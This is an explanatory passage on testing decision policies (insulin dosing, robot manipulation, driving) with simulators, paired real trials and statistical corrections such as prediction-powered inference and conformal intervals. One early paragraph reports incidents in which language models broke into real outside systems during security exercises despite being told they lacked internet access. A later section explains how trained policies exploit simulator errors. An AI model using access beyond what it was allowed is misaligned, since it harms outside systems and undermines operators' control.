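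With a 1% chance of error per step, the estimate can be wrong by up to 10% of the scale after ten decisions and up to 70% after 120. These are worst cases, and the actual error depends partly on how the policy responds. A dosing policy gives more insulin when glucose rises, which partly cancels an error in the model of the body. A driving policy may instead steer worse once the car has drifted sideways, because the view from there may be unlike anything in its training.

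The test is harmless only if the policy's commands reach nothing outside the simulator, and testers have to check that too. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's language models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they had it because of a configuration mistake.

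### Simulators built from known mechanisms

Some simulators are built from equations that describe how a system works. Relying on them means assuming that the equations have the right form and that their parameter values cover the people or objects the policy will act on. The advantage of these simulators is that a mechanism can hold for actions missing from the records. For example, insulin lowers glucose by the same processes whether or not a doctor has ever given a particular dose at a particular hour.

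The best-known medical example is the UVA/Padova simulator of type 1 diabetes. Zhu and colleagues used a customized version. Kovatchev, Breton and colleagues built the simulator at the universities of Virginia and Padua and describe it in *In Silico Preclinical Trials* (2009). It tracks glucose from the stomach through the gut and blood into the tissues. Insulin increases the tissues' use of glucose and reduces the liver's output of it. The model has 26 adjustable parameters, and different settings produce 300 virtual people: 100 adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. Separate models simulate the errors of three commercial glucose sensors and the delays of two insulin pumps.

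According to Kovatchev and colleagues, the FDA accepted the simulator in January 2008 as a substitute for animal trials in preclinical testing of control strategies for an artificial pancreas, which links a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. In April 2008 the agency allowed a trial of one such system in people, with simulation as the only evidence of its safety and effectiveness. Cobelli (2022), another of the simulator's developers, dates the two decisions to January 18 and April 17.

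The acceptance did not allow simulation to replace human trials. Kovatchev and colleagues write that simulation is a prerequisite for clinical trials but "not a substitute for" them, and warn that good results in the simulator don't guarantee good results in patients. The acceptance also doesn't apply to policies for other diseases or show that any particular dosing policy is safe.

*The university of Virginia/Padova type 1 diabetes simulator matches the glucose traces* (2014), by the simulator's developers, reports that patients in later closed-loop trials had low glucose much more often than the virtual patients did. A policy could therefore have passed testing in the 2008 version with an underestimated rate of low glucose, the most immediate danger from insulin. The developers revised the model in 2013. *A statistical virtual patient population for the glucoregulatory system in type 1*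 explains that they changed how strongly insulin acts when glucose is already low and added glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose.

The virtual patients in the 2008 version also responded to insulin the same way all day, because nobody had measured the daily variation well enough to model it. This error may matter little over a single meal, but a longer simulation repeats it at every meal. Visentin, Schiavon and colleagues (2018) describe a later version in *The UVA/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Goes From Single Meal to Single Day*. They added variation in insulin sensitivity and extended the range in which they consider the model valid from one meal to one day. That range still excluded exercise, according to *A metamodel-based flexible insulin therapy for type 1 diabetes patients subjected to aerobic physical activity*.

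The simulator is fast and can reproduce accidents. *Diabetes Technology*, a 2012 review, reports that simulating one patient's day under closed-loop control takes less than two seconds. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* lists events that are rare in trials but easy to simulate, such as sensor dropouts, large calibration errors and meals the patient forgot to announce. A simulator can test a sensor failure just after a large dose on every virtual patient, even though a trial of 50 people might never include one.

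Zhu and colleagues first trained their policy on an average virtual adult or adolescent, then adjusted it to each of 10 virtual adults and 10 virtual adolescents. Compared with the standard calculator, the policy raised time in the target glucose range from 74.1% to 80.9% for adults and from 54.9% to 61.6% for adolescents, and it reduced low glucose. They did not test the policy on patients' records, because the records don't show the glucose levels that would have followed the policy's doses.

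Twenty virtual patients is a small sample. Simulating thousands of days would give precise averages for those 20, but little information about types of patients not among them. Even if the policy harmed none of the 20, it could still harm up to 14% of the virtual population they came from.

### Comparing simulated robots with real ones

Robotics has better evidence on whether simulated results match reality, because researchers can easily repeat a failed grasp. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024) tested the same policies on real robots and in a set of simulated tasks called SIMPLER. The policies all learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning.

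They tried to reduce two differences between the simulator and the laboratory. To match the movement, they replayed recorded commands in the simulator and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated arm until it followed the real arm's path. To match the appearance, they put a photograph of the real room behind the simulated objects, copied the surfaces of real objects onto the simulated ones and adjusted the colours of the arm.

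Partial visual matching could be worse than none. In the drawer tasks, simulated and real success rates differed by an average of 27 percentage points with no matching, 33 points when the drawer and arm were matched but the background was not, and 14 points when all three were matched. Li and colleagues suspect that the inconsistent appearance of a partly matched scene disrupts the policies' behavior.

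The main comparison covered six robot policies on three tasks: picking up a drink can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. Three of the six were versions of RT-1 from different stages of training. For each task, the researchers calculated the correlation between the policies' real and simulated success rates. These correlations averaged 0.924.

They compared this with a test that needs no simulator, which shows a policy the images from a recorded demonstration and measures how far its actions are from the demonstrator's. The average correlation between this score and real success was only 0.308. The recorded images don't show the results of the policy's mistakes, so a policy can score well and still knock the can over.

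The table shows results for picking up the can and for a longer task, not included in the three-task average, in which the robot had to open a drawer and put an apple in it.

| Policy | Can: real | Can: simulated | Apple: real | Apple: simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1, fully trained | 85% | 86% | 19% | 6% |
| RT-1, 15% of training | 92% | 71% | 19% | 13% |
| RT-1-X | 76% | 57% | 41% | 21% |
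| RT-2-X | 91% | 79% | 7% | 4% |
| Octo-Base | 29% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| RT-1, start of training | 13% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The correlation for the can was 0.976, but much of it comes from the gap between the four good policies and the two poor ones. Among the four good policies alone, the correlation is about 0.62, and the policy with the highest real success rate ranked third in the simulator. With 75 real attempts per policy, the differences in real success rate among the top three are small enough to be due to chance.

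Li and colleagues also used a measure that takes account of how much a ranking mistake matters, the *mean maximum rank violation*:

$$\text{MMRV}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\Big(|R_i-R_j|\cdot\mathbf 1\big[\text{the simulator puts } i \text{ and } j \text{ in the wrong order}\big]\Big)$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. On the can task, the simulator ranked the fully trained RT-1 above two policies that did 5 and 7 points better in reality. The violation averaged over the six policies is 0.031. Over the three tasks it averaged 0.056, against 0.375 for the comparison with recorded actions.

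Six policies are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the standard formula, the 0.855 correlation found for moving objects has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.14 to 0.98, and even that assumes the six policies are independent. The researchers compared only three policies on a second robot.

Evidence for a simulator is more persuasive when the simulator predicts a result before the real trial. In the simulator, Octo-Base was very sensitive to the colour of the robot's arm, and RT-1-X was less so. When the researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate at picking up the can fell from 29% to zero, and RT-1-X's fell from 76% to 52%.

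The simulator could also run tests judged too risky for the real robot. The operators stopped the real drawer test of the barely trained RT-1 after two attempts because they thought it might damage the robot. The simulated test ran to the end and gave a success rate of 14%, but a success rate alone does not show the risk of damage.

### Models learned from data

When nobody knows the equations that govern a system, as with sepsis, researchers can train a model to predict the next state from the current state and action. The simple sepsis simulator used to test annotations runs on hand-written rules, so it is useful for checking estimators, but doctors can learn little from it about real patients. A model trained on hospital records would look more realistic, but using it requires assuming that the patterns in those records would still hold under a different treatment policy.

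Hidden differences between patients, which can mislead the estimators, can also break that assumption. Suppose 1,000 patients have identical charts, but half of them look worse to the doctor at the bedside. Only 40% of those who look worse recover, compared with 80% of the others. A drug has no effect on either group, but doctors give it to 90% of the patients who look worse and 10% of the rest. In the records, 44% of treated patients and 76% of untreated patients recover. A model trained on these records will predict that withholding the drug raises the recovery rate by 32 percentage points.

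When a policy makes a series of decisions, the model also has to make predictions from its own earlier predictions. It may forecast the next hour accurately from real measurements but be inaccurate by hour 20, when every input is something it predicted earlier. Researchers can check for this by simulating whole stays under the doctors' policy and comparing them with real stays held back from training. Even if the two match well, the model may still be wrong about states that only the new policy would reach.

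For robots, the learned model can be a video generator. It takes recent camera images and the robot's next movement, and produces the images that should follow. The policy then uses those images to choose another movement. At the end, a person or another model judges from the video whether the robot succeeded. Nobody has to build each object by hand or measure its friction, which is most of the work in building a physics simulator.

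But nothing forces the generated video to obey physics. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out that an image may show an object's shape while leaving its mass, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain, and that a closed gripper does not prove a secure grasp. If most of the training videos show successful grasps, the generator may make a cup rise with the gripper even though the fingers missed the handle. The policy then continues from a success that would not have happened, and the judge sees a convincing video of it. Small visual errors also carry over into later frames, so a cup hidden behind the arm may reappear in a different place.

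A comparison with real success rates, like the one for SIMPLER, is therefore even more necessary for a video model. The comparison should include policies that often fail, because a video model that turns failures into successes could look accurate if every policy tested were good.

### Real scenes with limited changes

Driving researchers can also start from a real recording and change only a little of it. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach to approximate a closed-loop test.

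An ordinary open-loop test scores only the path a policy plans from a recorded scene, so it doesn't measure whether the policy can recover after drifting out of its lane. A full simulator does, but it has to generate new images many times a second while the policy drives.

Pseudo-simulation prepares the new images beforehand. The researchers build a three-dimensional model of the scene from each recording, then render the views a car might have four seconds later if it had ended up somewhere other than where the human driver did. The positions are half a metre apart across the road, up to 2 metres to each side, and 5 metres apart along it. The researchers give each position a plausible heading and recent motion from a similar stretch of human driving.

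The test has two stages. In the first, the policy plans four seconds of driving from the real images. A simplified overhead simulation carries out the plan, with other vehicles reacting by a fixed rule, and scores it for things like collisions, staying on the road and progress. In the second, the policy plans again from each of the prepared positions. The positions closest to where its own first plan ended count most:

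$$s=s_1\,\frac{\sum_i w_i\,s_{2,i}}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x_i-\hat x\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)$$

Here $s_1$ is the score for the first plan, $\hat x$ is the car's endpoint under that plan, and $s_{2,i}$ is the score from prepared position $x_i$. The default $\sigma^2$ is 0.1. With distances in metres, a position half a metre from the endpoint has 29% of the weight of a position exactly at the endpoint, and a position a metre away has less than 1%. Suppose a policy scores 0.9 for the first plan, then 0.8 from a position at its endpoint and 0.4 from a position half a metre to the side. The weighted second score is 0.71 and the final score is 0.64.

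Cao and colleagues compared scores from the two-stage test with those from nuPlan, an established closed-loop simulator, for 83 driving policies. Some policies followed fixed rules and others had learned from recordings of human driving. The two-stage scores had a correlation of 0.89 with the closed-loop scores, against 0.83 for a single-stage test, so they accounted for about 80% of the variation in closed-loop scores instead of 70%. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's had almost no correlation with the closed-loop scores. The two-stage test needed about 13 plans per scene, while the closed-loop simulator needed 80.

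This correlation is firmer than SIMPLER's because it covers 83 policies, but the reference was another simulator. Cao and colleagues state that they have not shown a correlation with real driving. The policies also received the true positions of surrounding objects instead of having to find them in images, so the comparison did not test the rendering.

A separate experiment compared how a policy that drives from camera images scored on real and rendered images. It scored 62.3 out of 100 on real images and 61.0 on images rendered from the same positions. On images rendered from positions displaced from the original ones, its score fell to 44.2. The policy identified roads and vehicles about equally well in both rendered sets, so most of the drop probably came from its difficulty in recovering from the displacement rather than from poor images.

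The method assumes that the scene looks as rendered from a few metres away, and that other drivers react in a simple way. The policy restarts only once and the whole test lasts eight seconds, so errors have little time to accumulate, but the test will miss a mistake that takes half a minute to develop. The test also doesn't count a violation if the human driver committed it too, which avoids penalizing a sensible detour around a parked car but may hide some bad driving.

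If a car moves half a metre to the left, buildings and road markings stay where they are, so most of a recorded drive remains valid. Medicine has no close equivalent, because changing the dose of a drug may make every later measurement in the patient's record wrong.

### Why a good ranking doesn't give the failure rate

Most of this evidence concerns whether a simulator ranks policies correctly. Li and colleagues say this was their aim, and that they did not expect to reproduce real success rates. A correct ranking is enough for choosing which policy to develop further, but a hospital or car maker deciding whether a policy is safe to use needs to know how often it will fail.

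A high correlation between simulated and real crash rates doesn't show that the simulated rates are accurate, because correlation doesn't change when every simulated rate is multiplied by the same positive number. Suppose three cars crash on 1, 2 and 4 of every 10,000 real trips, and a simulator predicts 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. The correlation is 1, even though each predicted rate is a tenth of the real one.

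Similarly, in SIMPLER's apple task, the simulator made no ranking errors and the correlation was 0.969, but most of the simulated success rates were about half the real ones or less. With only 27 real attempts per policy, chance could explain some of the difference. Chance is a less likely explanation in the can task, where the partly trained RT-1 failed in 8% of real attempts and 29% of simulated ones.

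Li and colleagues also varied the weight of the can and the friction of the gripper. This changed success rates by up to 15%, yet the correlation with real results stayed between 0.957 and 0.990. They take this as a sign that the simulator's physics don't need to be precise, which is true for ranking policies. But because the correlation was high at every setting, it can't be used to determine which setting gives the right failure rate.

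The direction of a simulator's error matters. SIMPLER mostly underestimated the robots' performance, which could lead researchers to reject a good policy. Pseudo-simulation also tends to give lower scores than the closed-loop simulator, because it deliberately puts the car in awkward positions. The 2008 diabetes simulator produced too few episodes of low glucose, a dangerous error because it could make an unsafe policy look safe. Researchers need real trials to find out which way a simulator errs and by how much, but they can combine a few real trials with many simulated ones.

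### How a policy exploits a simulator's errors

A simulator that is accurate on average for ordinary policies can still be very wrong about the policy that scores highest in it. A high score can come from good decisions or from simulator errors that happen to favour the policy, and choosing the top scorer selects for both.

Suppose many policies are equally good in reality, and the simulator's estimate of each one's success rate is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best-looking of 10 policies will appear about 8 points better than it is, and the best-looking of 1,000 about 16 points better. Running each policy for longer in the simulator doesn't reduce this bias, because the simulator's errors repeat in every run.

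Reinforcement learning makes this worse when the policy trains in the simulator, because training tries many actions and reinforces whatever earns more reward. If a simulated robot slides along a wall instead of stopping when it hits one, the policy may learn to steer into walls because sliding gets it to the goal faster. Li and colleagues cite earlier research on navigation robots noting that policies trained in simulation may exploit a simulator's imperfections this way.

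An insulin policy could do the same in a simulator that produces too few episodes of low glucose, where a larger dose brings down high readings with almost no penalty. The reward that Zhu and colleagues used penalizes a low reading almost twice as heavily as a moderately high one, but this has no effect if low readings never appear. A policy trained there could learn to give doses that score very well in the simulator but are too large for real patients. Zhu and colleagues' limits on the multipliers would reduce this danger but not remove it, because the policy could still double part of the standard dose.

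Their comparison also favoured the learned policy, which was trained and tested in the same simulator. The gain of nearly 7 percentage points in adults may therefore include some adaptation to the simulator. SIMPLER's good correlation does not reduce this concern, because its policies were trained on real demonstrations and could not have adapted to the simulator's faults.

A fairer test would use a second simulator with different equations, such as the one researchers at Cambridge University built for type 1 diabetes, which has its own virtual patients. If a policy's advantage disappears there, or when testers make the virtual patients somewhat more sensitive to insulin, the policy has probably learned something about the first simulator that isn't true of people. If the advantage remains, the evidence is stronger, but both simulators may have the same flaw. For example, if both leave out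 exercise, neither can show that a policy fails during exercise.

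## Correcting simulated results with real outcomes

Two simulators can share a flaw, but real outcomes can show how far off a simulator is. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a few real outcomes to measure a simulator's average error, removes that error from many simulated results, and gives a margin of error for the corrected estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues designed the method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) for any situation where predictions are much easier to obtain than measurements.

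### How the correction works

Researchers run the policy on $N$ cases in the simulator only, and on a random sample of $n$ cases both in the simulator and in reality. If $f(X)$ is the simulated result for case $X$ and $Y$ is the real one, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)+\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(Y_j-f(X_j)\big)$$

Suppose a robot policy succeeds in 80% of 10,000 simulated cases. Researchers then pick another 100 cases at random and run each one both in simulation and on the real robot. The policy succeeds in 74 of them in simulation and 62 on the real robot. Adding this difference to the original simulated rate gives a corrected estimate of 0.80 + (0.62 − 0.74) = 0.68.

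The simulator overestimated success by 12 points on the 100 paired cases, so the corrected estimate drops from 80% to 68%. This is still above the real success rate of 62% on those cases because their simulated success rate was lower than that of the rest. A 6-point gap could easily arise by chance in a sample of that size.

The 95% confidence interval is

$$\hat V_{\text{PPI}}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{Y-f}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

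The first term depends on how often simulated and real outcomes differ in individual cases. Suppose they differ in 20 of the 100 cases, with only the simulated robot succeeding in 16 and only the real one in 4. The margin of error is then 8.5 percentage points, compared with 9.5 for the 100 real trials alone. Reaching the same precision with real trials alone would take about 126 of them.

Using a million simulated cases instead of 10,000 would hardly change the margin, because the first term depends only on the 100 paired cases. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026) criticize such methods in general because simulated data can be generated quickly and easily, but the estimates don't improve in proportion.

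The simulator can even make the estimate worse. With many simulated cases, the correction helps only if the differences $Y-f$ vary less than the real outcomes do. In this example, that requires a correlation above about 0.45 between simulated and real results. Analysts can reduce the danger by multiplying every simulated result by a weight $\lambda$. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate has no bias for any fixed $\lambda$, and $\lambda=0$ ignores the simulator altogether. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, give the variance under the best weight, where $\rho$ is the correlation:

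$$\operatorname{Var}=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\Big(1-\frac{N}{N+n}\,\rho^2\Big)$$

The table applies both versions to the robot example, always with 74 simulated and 62 real successes in the paired cases.

| Paired cases with different results | Correlation | Margin, simulator at full weight | Margin, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 100 | 0.76 | 6.4 points | 6.3 points |
| 20 of 100 | 0.57 | 8.5 points | 7.8 points |
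| 40 of 100 | 0.10 | 12.2 points | 9.5 points |
| Real trials only | – | 9.5 points | 9.5 points |

In practice, analysts must estimate the best weight from the same few real trials, which adds error. *No Free Lunch* (2025) proves, for normally distributed results, that two standard versions of the tuned method always do worse than real data alone when the correlation is zero. When it isn't zero, they help only above a minimum sample size.

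The paired cases also have to be a random sample of the cases the policy will face. In the example, the 6 points added to the real success rate come entirely from the simulator's higher score on the other 10,000 cases than on the paired ones. If those 10,000 cases were easier for some reason other than chance, the 6 points would be an error that the margin doesn't cover.

In medicine, the bigger obstacle is that the method requires real outcomes from the target policy. A hospital would have to treat 100 patients as the policy recommends, so the method can make a first trial more informative but can't help the hospital decide whether to start one.

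### Real trials saved in robotics and driving

Roboticists can run paired trials more easily. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), Badithela, Snyder and colleagues trained one policy to pick up a tomato and put it on a plate, then tested it on about 120 other objects, mostly toy kitchen items. They made a 3D model of each object from a photograph and repeated the real trials in a simulator. They gave partial credit, for example when the robot grasped an object but failed to release it over the plate.

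With 60 paired objects and 700 extra simulated ones, the 90% confidence interval narrowed from 0.187 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reaching the same width with real tests alone would have taken about 80 objects. Each object took five real attempts, so using simulation avoided around 100 real attempts.

They also tested a general-purpose robot policy called π0, with objects placed in one of four positions. Using the simulator reduced the number of real trials needed by a little over 20%. When the researchers left out the fourth and hardest position, the correlation between simulated and real scores fell from 0.59 to −0.05, and the simulator no longer reduced the number of trials needed. Much of its value had apparently come from predicting that the policy would do worse in that position.

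The extra simulated objects came from a library of 3D models, not from the collection of real ones. The researchers removed library objects that were unlike any real object in kind or shape, but the guarantee requires both sets to come from the same population. If the library objects were easier to grasp than the real ones, the estimate would be too high.

The largest reduction in real trials comes from a driving study by Luo and colleagues, who used a simulator that rebuilds recorded drives. Across 138 real intersection scenes, the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995 with the same distance in the rebuilt versions. Adding 781 simulated scenes made the estimate from the 138 real ones as precise as an estimate from 807 real scenes alone. The added scenes can come from recordings of human drivers, so the new policy doesn't have to drive them on real roads.

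Such a high correlation is less surprising given that the rebuilt scene contains the same vehicles in the same places as the real one. An average distance is also a poor indicator of how often the car will crash. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method estimates only averages and leaves out the rare, severe outcomes that matter most for safety.

The paper's third test used a four-legged robot that follows speed commands. Simulated errors hardly predicted real ones in this test, and a model trained on 40 of the 200 pairs to translate simulated errors into real ones reduced the variance by 6%. The paper equates this reduction with running 38% more real tests, but variance is inversely proportional to the number of tests, so it is equivalent to only about 6% more.

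| Test | Paired real cases | Correlation | Real cases needed without the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy, new objects | 60 | 0.72 | about 80 |
| π0, four positions | 60 | 0.59 | about 75 |
| π0, three positions | 60 | −0.05 | no saving |
| Driving, intersections | 138 | 0.995 | 807 |
| Four-legged robot, no translation model | 200 | 0.07 | 201 |

Pairing isn't always possible, for instance if nobody can measure exactly where a real block lay. Luo, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *X4Val*, instead train a model on any related results, such as simulations or tests of earlier policies, to predict how the new policy will do in each case. They then use a few real tests of the new policy to correct the model's average error. With 5,000 results from five earlier driving policies, 200 tests of a new one gave an estimate as precise as about 325 tests alone would have, although the experiment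 used a closed-loop simulator in place of real driving. The tests used for the correction must still be run in the conditions in which the policy will operate, even though the related results can come from anywhere.

Developers often want to know which of two policies is better, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) points out that existing methods for combining real and simulated trials don't address this. Better scoring may reduce the number of real trials needed by more than simulation does. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison method that cut real trials by about 45% by scoring how far a robot got instead of only whether it succeeded.

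### Using the log in place of new trials

When the target policy can't be tried, the only real outcomes are those in the log. *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) uses importance weights so that those outcomes can substitute for real trials of the target policy. It offers two methods, DR-PPI for the average over all starting states and CP-Gen for a single starting state, such as patients at one stage of a disease.

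DR-PPI works as follows:

1. Split the log into two halves and train a generative model on the first. The model learns to produce artificial trajectories.
2. Simulate many trajectories under the target policy and average their total rewards.
3. For each real trajectory in the second half, simulate several more under the target policy from the same starting state.
4. Multiply the real trajectory's total reward by its importance weight, and subtract the average of the simulated rewards.
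5. Average these differences and add the result to the average from step 2.
6. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two estimates.

For the first split, with $J(\tau)$ as the total reward of trajectory $\tau$ and a tilde marking simulated trajectories, the formula is

$$\hat V_1=\frac1{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}J(\tilde\tau_i)+\frac{1}{n/2}\sum_{j\in D_2}\Big(\rho_j J(\tau_j)-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}J(\tilde\tau_{j,m})\Big)$$

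If the simulated average is 0.80 overall and 0.74 from the second half's starting states, and the weighted real average is 0.62, the estimate is again 0.68. But the 0.62 is now an importance sampling estimate, which can have high variance.

Mandyam and colleagues prove that, with a large enough log and enough simulated trajectories, DR-PPI's 95% interval contains the policy's true value at least 95% of the time, even if the generative model is wrong. They assume that the behaviour policy has some chance of taking any action the evaluated policy might take, that its action probabilities are known, and that rewards and importance weights are bounded. The proof holds for ordinary, weighted and per-decision importance sampling.

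Both simulated averages in the formula come from running the target policy from typical starting states, so they cancel on average and leave only the weighted real rewards. A bad model therefore adds no bias, but a good model can't make up for wrong weights. Although "DR" stands for doubly robust, DR-PPI lacks the doubly robust estimator's protection when the action probabilities are wrong and the model is right.

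DR-PPI also gains less precision from a good model than the doubly robust estimator does. In the potassium example, all patients are alike, so DR-PPI subtracts the same prediction from every record, which removes no variation. With ordinary weights, its standard error is 12.4 percentage points, the same as for importance sampling without a model. The doubly robust estimator multiplies the prediction by the weight before subtracting it, which reduces the standard error to about 5.7 points if the model is accurate.

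### An interval for one starting state

CP-Gen uses *conformal prediction*, which puts limits around a prediction without assuming anything about the shape of its errors. Suppose a model predicts how long patients will stay in hospital, and analysts check it on 19 patients who weren't in its training data. If the next patient comes from the same population, that patient's error is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 20, so it has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest. If the analysts take the largest of the 19 errors and extend the interval that far above and below the new prediction, it will contain the patient's actual stay at least 95% of the time. This holds even for a terrible model, but the interval will be wide because the errors are large.

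In off-policy evaluation, the logged errors arose under the doctors' policy, so the next case under the target policy can't be assumed to come from the same population. Weighted conformal prediction weights each error by how much more or less likely its trajectory would be under the target policy. If one trajectory carries most of the weight, the prediction limits depend mainly on that trajectory's error.

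CP-Gen has five steps:

1. Split the log and train a generative model on one half.
2. For every logged trajectory, simulate others from the same starting state under the behaviour policy, and record the difference between the real and simulated total rewards.
3. Give each difference a weight, using the action probabilities of both the real and the simulated trajectory. Average the weights over trajectories from the first half that have similar starting states and similar differences.
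4. For the starting state of interest, find the limits that contain the middle 95% of the weighted differences in the second half.
5. Simulate the target policy from that state, average the rewards and add the two limits.

In one published test, the model's estimate of a simulated robot's reward was 1,394. The limits on the difference between the true reward and this estimate were about +570 and +610, which gave an interval of 1,964 to 2,004 that contained the true value of 1,990.

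Averaging over similar trajectories in step 3 is necessary because two trajectories almost never match exactly when measurements are continuous. It also weakens the guarantee. Instead of 95%, the coverage is at least 95% minus a loss on the order of

$$n^{-1/2}\,\epsilon_s^{-3d/2}\,\epsilon_r^{-3/2}+\epsilon_s+\epsilon_r$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $\epsilon_s$ and $\epsilon_r$ set how similar the starting states and the differences must be, and $d$ is the number of measurements in the state. The bound also assumes that similar patients receive similar treatment and respond in similar ways. Wide neighbourhoods mix patients who differ, and narrow ones contain too few trajectories. With the 20 measurements in the hospital data, halving $\epsilon_s$ multiplies the first term by about a billion. This is a worst case, but it means that the theorem offers little reassurance for a detailed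 medical record.

Also, the theorem covers the difference between one real and one simulated trajectory, while the policy's value is an average over trajectories. If real and simulated rewards agree for 98% of patients but the other 2% do 1,000 points worse in reality, the simulator overestimates the policy's value by 20 points. The middle 95% of the differences are all zero, so CP-Gen would return the simulator's figure with no margin. Rare deaths with a large penalty could have this effect.

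### How the intervals performed

Mandyam and colleagues tested both methods in four settings: a simulated shop that decides how much stock to order over 20 days, the sepsis simulator with eight treatment combinations, a two-dimensional running robot with up to 1,000 steps per run, and real potassium records from MIMIC-IV. For the potassium records, they split doses into low and high, as in *APRIL*, and used the same questionable "true" value.

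The robot test was repeated 25 times and the others 50 times to count how often the 95% intervals contained the true value. The table also gives the widths of DR-PPI's interval in one run and of the narrowest successful interval from a method that used only real data.

| Setting | CP-Gen coverage | DR-PPI coverage | DR-PPI width | Narrowest with real data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering | 98% | 96% | 1,918 | 1,930 |
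| Sepsis | 92% | 96% | 1.19 | 1.23 |
| Running robot | 92% | 96% | 282 | 272 |
| Potassium | 94% | 98% | 1.19 | 1.09 |

With so few repetitions, all eight coverage rates are compatible with the intended 95%. But the artificial trajectories hardly narrowed DR-PPI's intervals, which were slightly narrower than those of the best alternative in two settings and slightly wider in the other two. One would expect this if the estimate is mostly importance sampling.

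Most of the intervals are also too wide to guide a decision. In the stock-ordering test, the true value was −429 and the interval ran from −2,106 to −188. The potassium interval ran from 0.29 to 1.48. If each patient can earn at most 1 point for reaching the normal range, that interval rules out only values below 0.29.

Reporting a wide interval that reflects the real uncertainty is still better than adding artificial trajectories to the log as if they were real. Importance sampling on the enlarged log gave intervals that missed the true value in all four settings. In the sepsis test, the interval lay close to zero and was only 0.008 wide, while the true value was −0.56.

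CP-Gen's results for single starting states are more promising but less consistent. The baseline is an earlier conformal method that uses only real trajectories.

| Setting | True value | Earlier method | CP-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ordering | −413 | −6,040 to 2,510 | −4,449 to 1,082 |
| Sepsis | −0.40 | −1 to 0 | −1.36 to 0.54 |
| Running robot | 1,990 | 1,750 to 1,940 | 1,964 to 2,004 |
| Potassium | 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.98 to 1.10 |

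The paper counts the earlier method's interval for the robot as a success, even though the true value lies above it. CP-Gen did better in three settings and worse in the sepsis simulator, where its interval was almost twice as wide. The potassium result is striking because the model alone had predicted 0.69.

Mandyam and colleagues suggest using whichever of DR-PPI and importance sampling gives the narrower interval, and leave a rigorous rule for choosing between them to future work. Choosing the narrower interval after seeing both can reduce coverage below 95%, because an interval is sometimes narrow only because the sample happened to miss the unusual cases.

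### Errors that remain

Both PERRY methods can fail if analysts misjudge the behaviour policy's action probabilities. In the stock-ordering test, the behaviour policy chose each of 11 order sizes with probability 0.091. In their calculations, the researchers raised five of these probabilities and lowered five others by the same amount.

| Error in each probability | CP-Gen coverage | DR-PPI coverage |
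|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 96% |
| 0.005 | 92% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 82% |
| 0.03 | 80% | 72% |

An error of 0.01 is about 11% of the true probability. If all the errors in a trajectory are in the same direction, its weight is off by a factor of eight after 20 decisions. The intervals don't widen to reflect this error because they account only for chance. A hospital would need to know the true probabilities to run this check on its own log.

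The researchers also cap weights at the square root of the number of trajectories. This prevents extremely wide intervals but biases the estimate, and their theorems don't account for the bias.

States and actions missing from the real data cause a different problem. The policy in the earlier example splits patients equally between the high potassium dose and a drug new to the hospital. If the generative model correctly predicts that each helps 80% of patients, its estimate for the policy is 0.80. But with ordinary weights, the real outcomes average only 0.40, because the log has none for the new drug, so DR-PPI changes the correct estimate to 0.40. DM+-IS would have kept the model's correct prediction for the new drug.

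Paired trials avoid the missing-action problem, but a small sample can still miss rare cases. If 1% of patients have a condition that the simulator leaves out, there is a 37% chance that a random sample of 100 will include none of them. In that case, the corrected average would be off by at most about one percentage point, well within its margin of error. But if the policy kills those patients, their deaths would not appear in either the simulated runs or the 100 real ones.

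## Putting clinicians in a simulated ward with the system's advice

The methods described so far estimate what would happen if patients received the treatment the policy recommends. In a hospital, a doctor would usually decide whether to follow a dosing policy's advice, so a good policy doesn't guarantee good treatment. In a simulated ward with a mannequin as the patient, researchers can study how doctors respond to advice, including dangerous advice, without risk to anyone.

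### The value of doctor and policy together

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, describe the pair with a single number $\theta$, the share of the time that people follow the advice. The treatment that patients receive is then a mixture of the target policy and usual practice:

$$\pi_{\text{pair}}=\theta\,\pi_e+(1-\theta)\,\pi_b$$

A mixture of usual practice and the policy can be worth less than either alone, or more than either. In one of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's examples, usual practice is worth 0.50 and the policy 0.55. The policy's first recommendation leads to a situation that usual practice avoids, such as using a treatment new to the staff. The policy's next recommendation is right for that situation, but the staff's habitual choice is a serious mistake. If the staff follow half of the recommendations, the mixture is worth 0.275.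 Changing one reward so that the staff's habitual choice becomes the right one there raises the mixture's value to 0.775.

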